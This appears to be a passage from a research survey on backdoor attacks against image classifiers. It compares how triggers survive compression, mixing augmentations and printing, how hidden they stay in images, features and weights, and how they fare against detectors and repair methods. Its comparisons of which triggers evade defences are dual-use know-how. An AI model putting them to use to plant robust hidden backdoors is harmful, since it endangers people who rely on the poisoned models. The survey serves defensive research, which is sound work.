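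Compression may not explain the whole loss, because WaNet and BppAttack need special training to work well and the attacker in this test supplies only data. Still, ASR fell as image compression increased, and removing high frequencies from the poisoned test images also lowered it. Both results support the explanation based on fine detail.

Clean-label triggers were fragile as well. After lossy compression by a neural network, Narcissus had an ASR of 17.3% on GTSRB. Li, Chen and Chen then redesigned its noise pattern using a simulation of one such compressor, which raised the ASR on that compressor from 23.5% to 67.5%. The redesigned trigger reached only 11.1% on a different compressor, so preparing for one compressor may not help against another.

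Some attacks use JPEG compression as the trigger, so the model learns to recognise the traces it leaves in the poisoned images. These attacks need the clean images to be free of such traces. When all images went through the same compression, two of these attacks had success rates of only 23.2% and 27.1% on CIFAR-10.

There is less direct evidence on how patches and overlays hold up at ordinary JPEG quality. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack*, which introduced VSSC's edited objects, Wang and colleagues compressed test images at quality settings from 1 to 30 and reported that this could disable almost all the invisible triggers. Such low settings damage the whole picture, so the test does not show whether triggers survive at a typical setting of 75 or 90.

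Other recent tests suggest that some triggers survive compression until it is strong enough to degrade the image. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tested a detector for backdoors in pretrained image encoders, which caught slightly fewer attacks when images were compressed to quality 20. The attack did not succeed more often, so the paper infers that the trigger had stopped working in some images. In *BadDet+* (2026), which attacks object detectors, JPEG compression reduced the ASR only modestly but substantially lowered accuracy on clean images.

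### When the attacker controls the compression

An attacker who compresses the poisoned images can protect the trigger, because many compressors let the sender choose which regions to store more accurately. The recipient needs no special software to open the file. Li, Chen and Chen used more data for the regions with the most fine detail. With one neural compressor, this raised FTrojan's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to 94.9%.

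The protection does not last if someone compresses the image again. On GTSRB, the protected FTrojan trigger had an ASR of 89.3%, but further JPEG compression at quality 90 cut it to 25.6%.

Their second attack compresses the poisoned images so that squares of higher and lower quality alternate like a checkerboard, rather than adding a pattern to the pixels. The model learns to recognise this uneven quality, which clean images lack. With JPEG on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 97.2% and 100% on four networks.

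This trigger also withstood a second compression. With a 2×2 checkerboard, its ASR on GTSRB was 97.1% after JPEG compression at quality 90 and 79.6% at quality 50. With an 8×8 checkerboard, the figures were 96.6% and 73.3%. Compression at quality 50 weakened the attack but didn't make the model safe to use, and it also reduced benign accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points.

Blurring the training images with a 7×7 Gaussian filter gave a similar result, with an ASR of 96.2% for the coarser checkerboard and 80.7% for the finer one. Checkerboards with larger squares survive better because, like large patches, they do not depend on the finest detail.

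### Mixing training images

Some augmentations can stop a model from learning a patch trigger. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) compared two methods that combine pairs of training images. Mixup averages two whole images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area.

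They added 4×4 patches to CIFAR-10 images of the target class, kept the labels correct and trained a ResNet-18. They then measured how often the patch made images from one other class receive the target label. The results are averages of four runs:

| Training | ASR, all target images patched | Benign accuracy | ASR, 10% of target images patched | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
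| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

Mixup fails to prevent the backdoor when every target-class image has the patch, because it scales the patch and the target label by the same amount. If the target class is "truck" and mixup combines 70% of a patched truck image with 30% of a deer image, the patch appears at 70% strength and the label is 70% "truck". The model can still learn that a stronger patch makes "truck" more likely.

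CutMix can cut the patch into pieces, which is how Borgnia and colleagues explain its success as a defense. It can also weaken the link between the patch and its label. If CutMix pastes a rectangle from a truck image into a deer image, and the rectangle contains the whole patch but covers only a tenth of the picture, the patch is fully visible but the label is only 10% "truck".

Benign accuracy was low without mixing because a model trained with the patch on every truck image can learn to recognize the patch instead of the truck, and then it misclassifies trucks without the patch. Misclassifying most of one class out of ten would lower accuracy by about nine percentage points, close to the difference between 94% and 85%.

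A backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of 36% still works for an attacker who can try several times. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a stronger effect, with CutMix cutting the ASR from 98.3% to 14.1% in its most aggressive setting. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) warns that a version of CutMix that chooses the most influential region may paste complete triggers into clean images. The paper instead blends the two regions so that the trigger is not copied whole.

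These results are for patch triggers. CutMix may work less well against overlays and warps because they cover the whole image, so a pasted rectangle still contains a recognisable piece of the trigger.

Defenders can also search for an effective combination of transformations, as DeepSweep does. Liu and colleagues describe a two-stage defence of this kind. It first retrains the backdoored model on images altered with one set of transformations, which weakens the backdoor. It then applies a second set to incoming images, which disrupts what is left of the trigger. Retraining requires access to the model, whereas flipping or shrinking an incoming image does not.

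### Printing and photographing the image

Printing a triggered image and photographing the print combines several changes, including blur, noise, altered colours and small shifts in position. Wang and colleagues did this with nine kinds of trigger, using a ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate:

| Trigger | ASR, dog breeds | ASR, food |
|---|---|---|
| Corner patch (BadNets) | 0% | 6.7% |
| Optimised patch (TrojanNN) | 7.1% | 20.0% |
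| Blended overlay | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 9.5% | 33.3% |
| Colour reduction (BppAttack) | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Generated patch (input-aware attack) | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text (ISSBA) | 0% | 6.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 76.2% | 20.0% |
| Edited object (VSSC) | 97.6% | 93.3% |

The edited objects were a red flower for the dogs and nuts for the food. They appeared at many positions and sizes in the training images, so the model learned to tolerate small shifts. The corner patch was just as visible, but it always appeared in the same place. Its failure is consistent with the finding that a shift of two or three pixels can disable a patch.

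The warp's 76.2% ASR may overstate the trigger's effect, because that model classified only 33.3% of the clean dog photographs correctly and may assign the target label for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The test sets were also small. The percentages match counts out of 42 dog photographs and 30 food photographs, so one food photograph changes the ASR by more than three points.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on object detectors, a trigger's success also depended on the attacker's goal. They poisoned 10% of the training images to make the detector either miss objects or label them as aeroplanes. After printing and photographing, a patch still made 80.3% of objects disappear from the detector's output, but it produced the aeroplane label for only 27.3%. The corresponding rates were 39.9% and 10.5% for ISSBA's hidden text, and 98.7% and 79.8% for an edited lemon.

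### Uneven survival as a warning sign

A trigger that survives noise but not blur can be detected by that difference. TeCo, the detector by Liu and colleagues, checks for it by corrupting each incoming image in different ways.

On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, the detector's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.95 for all seven attacks, where random guessing would score 0.5. Its performance varied more on MobileViT, a small network that combines convolution with a transformer, and the AUROC fell to 0.68 for a stamped patch. Choosing a cut-off is also difficult without examples. With one fixed cut-off for every attack and dataset, the detector's accuracy was about 79%.

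Liu and colleagues also built attacks that train the model to respond to damage in the same way whether or not the trigger is present. This requires control of the training. They tried several strengths of this extra training, and the mildest gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adapted attack | ASR, ordinary attack | ASR, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
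| Patch | 0.91 | 0.67 | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Smooth low-frequency pattern | 0.94 | 0.87 | 98.9% | 94.8% |
| Hidden text (ISSBA) | 0.87 | 0.59 | 97.2% | 91.7% |

They conclude that avoiding the detector damages the attack. This is true of the patch, but the hidden-text attack became almost undetectable to TeCo while losing only 5.5 percentage points of ASR and about three of benign accuracy. The same adaptation failed on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where the AUROC remained at 0.91, so an attacker cannot rely on it.

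With 15 kinds of damage at five levels, the detector may need predictions for up to 75 damaged copies of each image. That is manageable for a door camera that checks a few faces an hour, but it adds a lot of computation for a service that classifies millions of pictures.

### Survival by trigger and transformation

The table below gives approximate ASRs for triggers without special preparation, except where the trigger is itself uneven compression. The flip and shrinking results come from Li, Zhai and colleagues, the results for JPEG on all images from Li, Chen and Chen, and the printing results from Wang and colleagues' dog photographs. Most blur results come from Qiao, Liu and colleagues' tests of low-frequency triggers, and those for worn objects from Wenger and colleagues.

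The datasets, networks and poisoning rates differ, so small differences between cells mean little. A dash means that these studies did not test the combination or did not report a figure for that trigger.

| Trigger | Flip | Shrink by 4 pixels and pad | Mild blur | JPEG on test images only | JPEG on all images | Print and photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 1% | 2% | – | – | – | 0% |
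| Symmetrical patch | 96–99% | 4–5% | – | – | – | – |
| Blended trigger | 1% | 2% | – | – | – | 26% |
| Stripes (SIG) | – | – | – | – | – | 10% |
| Warp (WaNet) | – | – | – | – | 17–73% | 76%, with poor benign accuracy |
| Colour reduction (BppAttack) | – | – | – | – | 13–44% | 10% |
| High-frequency waves (FTrojan) | – | – | 7% | Lower than LFBA | 11% | – |
| Low-frequency waves (LFBA) | – | – | 99% | Higher than FTrojan | – | – |
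| Frequencies the network is sensitive to (Hammoud and Ghanem) | – | – | – | Almost 0% | – | – |
| Hidden text (ISSBA) | – | – | – | – | – | 0% |
| Generated patch (input-aware attack) | – | – | – | – | – | 0% |
| Uneven compression | – | – | 99% | – | 97–100% | – |
| Edited object (VSSC) | – | – | – | – | – | 98% |
| Worn sunglasses or bandana | – | – | High | High | – | – |

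## Can one trigger be effective, hidden and robust at once?

The evidence so far suggests not. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten attacks on four datasets and three network architectures, and none was hard to notice in the image, the model's internal features and its weights all at once. They did not test whether the triggers survive image processing, so the evidence on robustness comes from other experiments.

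### Measuring a backdoor in three places

Tajalli and colleagues call any measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour a footprint. They looked for footprints in several places, using 16 measures. A small footprint does not prove that a backdoor is undetectable, because a defender may find something else to measure.

One measure of how much a trigger changes an image is the L1 distance, the total change across all pixels. By this measure, the BadNets patch changes the image much less than Blend's faint overlay does, although the patch's largest change to any single pixel is greater.

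For the internal features, the silhouette score measures how clearly the poisoned images form a separate group. For each image, let a be its average distance to the images in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a poisoned image lies 2 units from the other poisoned images and 5 units from the clean ones, its score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The average over all images is near 0 when the groups overlap and approaches 1 when they are far apart. Tajalli and colleagues first reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, which distorts distances, so the scores are more useful for comparing attacks than as absolute measures of separation.

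For the weights, trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how strongly single channels react to the trigger. A channel is the output of one filter, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512 of them. For channel k, with output fₖ:

TACₖ = average over x of ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(T(x))‖₂

If a few channels carry the backdoor, their TAC is much higher than that of the other channels, and a defender who finds them can prune them. Computing TAC requires the trigger, so it is useful to researchers but not to a defender who is still looking for the trigger.

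These are the results for four attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned:

| Attack | PSNR (higher = closer to the original) | Silhouette score | Highest TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 25.8 dB | 0.51 | 3.9 |
| Blend (overlay) | 21.0 dB | 0.47 | 3.1 |
| WaNet (warp) | 31.5 dB | 0.38 | 10.7 |
| BppAttack (colour reduction) | 40.5 dB | 0.50 | 8.5 |

WaNet and BppAttack change the image least, but the most sensitive channel reacts to them more than twice as strongly as to either of the older triggers. BppAttack's poisoned images also separate from clean images about as clearly as images with a patch do.

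Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, suspect that a trigger must rely on more influential features to reach the target label if it barely changes the pixels. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, suggest two reasons why poisoned images separate from clean ones in latent space: the trigger's signal has to outweigh everything else in the picture, and the network may learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with its main task. Both papers' explanations are plausible, but neither group tested its own directly.

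### Ten attacks compared

Three of the ten attacks are designed to leave little trace inside the model. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, by Qi and colleagues, are versions of the patch and the overlay meant to make the model's internal features for triggered and clean images overlap. Grond, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, uses faint noise and is also meant to keep the backdoor from concentrating in a few channels. A fourth attack, DFBA, edits the weights of a trained model so that it responds to a patch.

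To combine the measures, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks on each dataset and averaged the ranks. In this table, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
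| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST (sunset style) | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest trace in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Grond is the most balanced across the three, but it ranks near the middle for changes to the image. Its PSNR on CIFAR-10 is 30.7 dB, slightly worse than WaNet's.

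These numbers only rank the attacks against each other, so adding a very conspicuous attack would make the others look better. Two of Grond's four designers took part in the comparison, so it is not fully independent of Grond.

### Success depends on the setting

Most of these attacks look equally effective in the usual test, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, but they differ when the network or the poisoning rate changes. The first three columns below show the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, and the last shows it for ResNet-18 on Imagenette at 0.3%. DFBA needs no poisoned images.

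| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small | Imagenette, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 73.5% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 28.7% | 23.4% | 0.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% | 54.4% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.6% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% | 1.8% |
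| DFST | 100% | – | – | 99.7% |
| DFBA | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |

BadNets, the oldest attack, is among the most dependable. BppAttack works almost perfectly in the standard test but fails on the transformer ViT-Small and on Imagenette with few poisoned images. An attack success rate (ASR) of 1% is about what a clean model's mistakes would produce.

The ViT-Small results probably reflect this particular model more than transformers in general. Tajalli and colleagues trained it from scratch, and without a backdoor it was only 80.6% accurate, compared with 94.7% for ResNet-18. A network that performs poorly on the main task may also have difficulty learning a faint trigger. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022), the transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks and at least as vulnerable, in tests that included BadNets and WaNet.

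The trigger's shape may matter too. Transformers of this kind cut the image into square tiles before processing it, and *PASTA* (2026) cites earlier work in which tile-sized triggers worked better than blended ones.

On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch's attack success rate is unexpectedly lower with 5% of the data poisoned (30.1%) than with 0.3% (92.2%). On CIFAR-100, it is higher with 5% (66.7%) than with 0.3% (3.0%). An attacker who could not test the finished model would have trouble choosing a poisoning rate.

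### Why a failed attack can look well hidden

A model that never learned the trigger has nothing to hide. BppAttack on Imagenette shows the effect clearly:

| Poisoning rate | ASR | Silhouette score | Highest TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.6% | 0.61 | 59.2 |
| 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.23 | 0.4 |

Both rows use the same trigger. The second model hardly contains a backdoor, though the last two columns alone make its backdoor seem much better hidden than the first model's.

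Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their ranking without the weak attacks. Of the 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, 61 had an ASR of at least 60% and 51 had at least 80%. The attack with the smallest footprint in each place stayed the same. However, the 80% cut-off left only one combination each for Adap-Patch and Grond, two of the three top-ranked attacks, so there is little evidence for their ranking.

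The team then retrained both attacks 14 more times in those settings, with different random seeds and target labels. Every Grond run and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch runs reached an ASR of 80%. Adap-Patch's silhouette scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, while the lowest among 28 models with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack was 0.37. Grond also kept its advantage in every run on two of the three weight measures, but its TAC values overlapped with those of the other attacks.

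A backdoor can work well and still leave little trace in one place. Across all 76 combinations, though, the smallest footprints in the features and weights usually came with a lower ASR. There was almost no such trade-off in the image, where BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest footprints and ASRs close to 100%.

### How far the measures agree

If hidden backdoors shared one underlying quality, the 16 measures would rank them in roughly the same order. Tajalli and colleagues checked this with Spearman correlation, which is +1 if two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

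| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Features with features | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weights with weights | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Image with features | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image with weights | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Features with weights | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

A claim that a trigger is invisible therefore gives a defender almost no information about how well the backdoor is hidden inside the model. The study also describes a trade-off in which less visible triggers leave more obvious traces in the weights. The evidence for that is weaker, because the interval for the correlation between image and weights includes zero. It still does when attacks with an ASR below 60% are left out, which moves the correlation to −0.32.

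The clearest negative link is between L1 distance and TUP, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47. TUP is a channel's reaction to the trigger in the backdoored model divided by its reaction in a clean model, multiplied by how strongly the channel can amplify a signal. A trigger that changes the image a lot also causes a larger reaction in the clean model, which lowers TUP, so part of the negative link probably comes from the formula itself.

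Measures of the weights are also less stable than the others. When the team retrained four attacks with new random seeds, TAC typically varied by about 17%, compared with 3% for the silhouette score, so a small difference in TAC between two attacks may be due to chance.

### What happens when a defender repairs the model

Xu, Liu and colleagues provide a practical check on these footprints. They tested 12 earlier attacks and Grond against four pruning methods and five retraining methods. The table shows the average ASR that remained on CIFAR-10, with a 5% poisoning rate for the attacks that poison data:

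| Attack | ASR after pruning | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blend | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| WaNet | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| BppAttack | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Input-aware attack | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| DFST | 28.4% | 9.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| Narcissus | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Grond | 91.7% | 93.4% |

WaNet and BppAttack, though hard to see, were much easier to remove than a plain patch, which is consistent with the large traces they leave in the weights. However, averages hide large differences between repair methods. Blend's ASR was 100% after two retraining methods and below 2% after another.

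That last method, FT-SAM, evens out unusually large weights while it retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rates of all 12 earlier attacks to 24% or less, but left Grond's at 80%. It was less dependable on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where it left Narcissus's at 83%.

Grond's designers say that it is hidden everywhere, and it is the strongest candidate for such a backdoor. Their results support the claim better for the weights than for the image, where Tajalli and colleagues found several attacks that make smaller changes. Grond also requires control of training, and only one of its eight ResNet-18 models reached an ASR of 80% in the later comparison.

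Tajalli and colleagues also looked for links between footprints and the results of ten defences, after accounting for the dataset and the original ASR. Footprints in the weights were most closely related to the results of pruning and repair, while footprints in the features mattered more for detectors that examine features. No single measure predicted the outcome of every defence.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

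An attacker can also hide a backdoor by making it less reliable. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, the attacker supplies the finished model and weakens the link between the trigger and the target label. Accuracy on clean images stays about the same.

The study tested Neural Cleanse, STRIP, DeBackdoor and FreeEagle, a detector that looks for one class dominating the model's internal responses. All four detected patch and overlay backdoors at full strength but missed the weakened versions. On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle's score fell from 2.51 to 0.22. A score above 1 counts as a backdoor. DeBackdoor's score fell from 0.91 to 0.16, close to the clean model's 0.11.

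The argument is that a defender needs a pattern that stands out across many images, while an attacker who keeps a copy of the model can try many triggered images in private and needs to submit only one that works.

The weakened backdoor also left the model easier to manipulate. When a triggered image failed to produce the target label, about two steps of adversarial optimisation produced it, compared with about 30 for a clean image on a clean model. Because these cases differ in both image and model, testing triggered images on the clean model would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor. An attacker who can optimise every image could also use ordinary adversarial examples, which work without a backdoor.

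Given these results, a low ASR is a poor reason to declare a model safe, but they do not show that weak backdoors escape every defence. The study gives no numerical cut-off for a low ASR, and it tested only detectors, not pruning or retraining. A weak backdoor is also of little use to someone who gets only one attempt, such as a person walking up to a door camera.

### Does invisibility cost robustness?

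Hiding a trigger in faint, fine detail often makes it less robust, as FTrojan's waves and BppAttack's colour reduction showed in the tests of image processing. Making a trigger more robust can also make it easier to see. Turner and colleagues, for example, copied their patch into all four corners of the image to protect it from flips and crops during training.

Many visible triggers are fragile. An ordinary corner patch can fail after moving only three pixels, and Wang and colleagues found that strong blur disabled some visible triggers. *Poison Ink* (2021) attributes this fragility to the lack of any connection between a fixed pattern and the image beneath it. When processing changes the pattern, it no longer matches what the model learned. This explanation applies to both visible and invisible patterns.

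Some triggers are both hard to see and robust. LFBA's low-frequency waves had a PSNR of 44 dB and still worked on 98% of images after mild blurring. Li, Chen and Chen's uneven compression had a PSNR of 37.4 dB and survived a second round of compression at ordinary quality. Viewers in their test answered wrongly 52.4% of the time, about chance level, compared with 8.3% for a patch.

Software detected the uneven compression more easily. A simple detector trained on the spectra of these images was 87% accurate for the 2×2 checkerboard and 71% for the 8×8 one, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 60.5% when it was trained on one checkerboard and tested on the other, so a defender would need some idea of the pattern.

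*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) presents another exception. Its attack builds on features that images already contain, and still worked after JPEG compression of the test images. The evidence that the attack is hidden consists of image-quality scores, which do not measure how conspicuous the backdoor is inside the model.

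Robustness therefore depends less on how visible a trigger is than on whether its signal consists of coarse or fine detail and whether training included varied forms of the trigger.

Comparing visible and invisible triggers often also means comparing weaker and stronger attackers, which makes the results harder to interpret. In Tajalli and colleagues' ranking, the three attacks that change the image least all need more than access to the data. The five data-only attacks have an average image footprint of 0.63, compared with 0.44 for the four that control training.

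The same problem affects the compression tests, where WaNet and BppAttack had to work without the control of training that their designers assumed.

An attacker who controls training can also make triggers more robust directly. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that helped several kinds of trigger survive JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was almost unchanged at quality settings above 30. Li, Chen and Chen point out that such methods usually require the attacker to take part in training. Their own attack does not, but it requires the attacker to control how every image in the dataset is compressed.

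Access cannot be the whole explanation, since LFBA needs only poisoned data and a substitute network. The available experiments do not show how much access contributes. Researchers could test this by planting the same triggers with and without control of training, then applying the same compression to the test images.

### The triggers side by side

The table below gives the main results for each kind of trigger. The ASRs come from different datasets, networks and poisoning rates, so small differences mean little. For the first five rows and DFST, the ASRs are the lowest and highest that Tajalli and colleagues measured. "Prepared" means the attacker trained the model on altered versions of the trigger. A dash means the studies report no comparable result.

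| Trigger | Access needed | ASR | Stealth in the image | Stealth in features and weights | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped patch (BadNets) | Data | 87–100% | Visible | Poor in both | Below 50% after a shift of 2–3 pixels; near 100% under flips and shrinking if prepared |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | Data | 74–100% | Often noticeable | Middling in both | 1–2% after a flip or shrinking by 4 pixels; near 100% if prepared |
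| Optimised clean-label noise (Narcissus) | Data | 14–100% | Correct labels, but strong noise at test time | Fairly good in both | 17% after neural compression |
| Warp (WaNet) | Training | 22–100% | Hard to see | Middling in features, poor in weights | 17–79% after compression |
| Colour reduction (BppAttack) | Training | 1–100% | Very hard to see, but software can count the colours | Poor in both | 13–48% after compression |
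| Colour shift | Data | 98–100% | Noticeable, but may look natural | – | Natural tints might activate it |
| Rotation of 30° or more | Data | 62–93% | Obvious, but needs no editing | Mixed results in features | 94% on a real stop sign turned by 45° |
| Restyled picture (DFST) | Training | 99–100% | Obvious | Poor in features, middling in weights | – |
| High-frequency waves (FTrojan) | Data | Above 99% | Hard to see, but leaves marks in the spectrum | – | 7% after mild blur |
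| Low-frequency waves (LFBA) | Data and a substitute network | 99.9% | Hard to see | – | 98–99% after mild blur |
| Hidden text (ISSBA) | Data | 99–100% | Fairly hard to see | – | 0–7% after printing and photographing |
| Generated patch (input-aware attack) | Training | 99–100% | Visible and unnatural | Easy to remove by pruning or retraining | 0% after printing and photographing |
| Uneven compression | Data and control of compression | Nearly 100% | Very hard to see, but a trained detector finds many | – | 73–97% after a second compression |
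| Edited object (VSSC) | Data | 90–96% | Visible but plausible | Harder to remove than a patch | 93–98% after printing; 60–65% with real objects |
| Worn object | Data and presence at the scene | 58–100% | Visible but ordinary | Detectors often miss it | 5–11% in difficult conditions; 78–82% if prepared |
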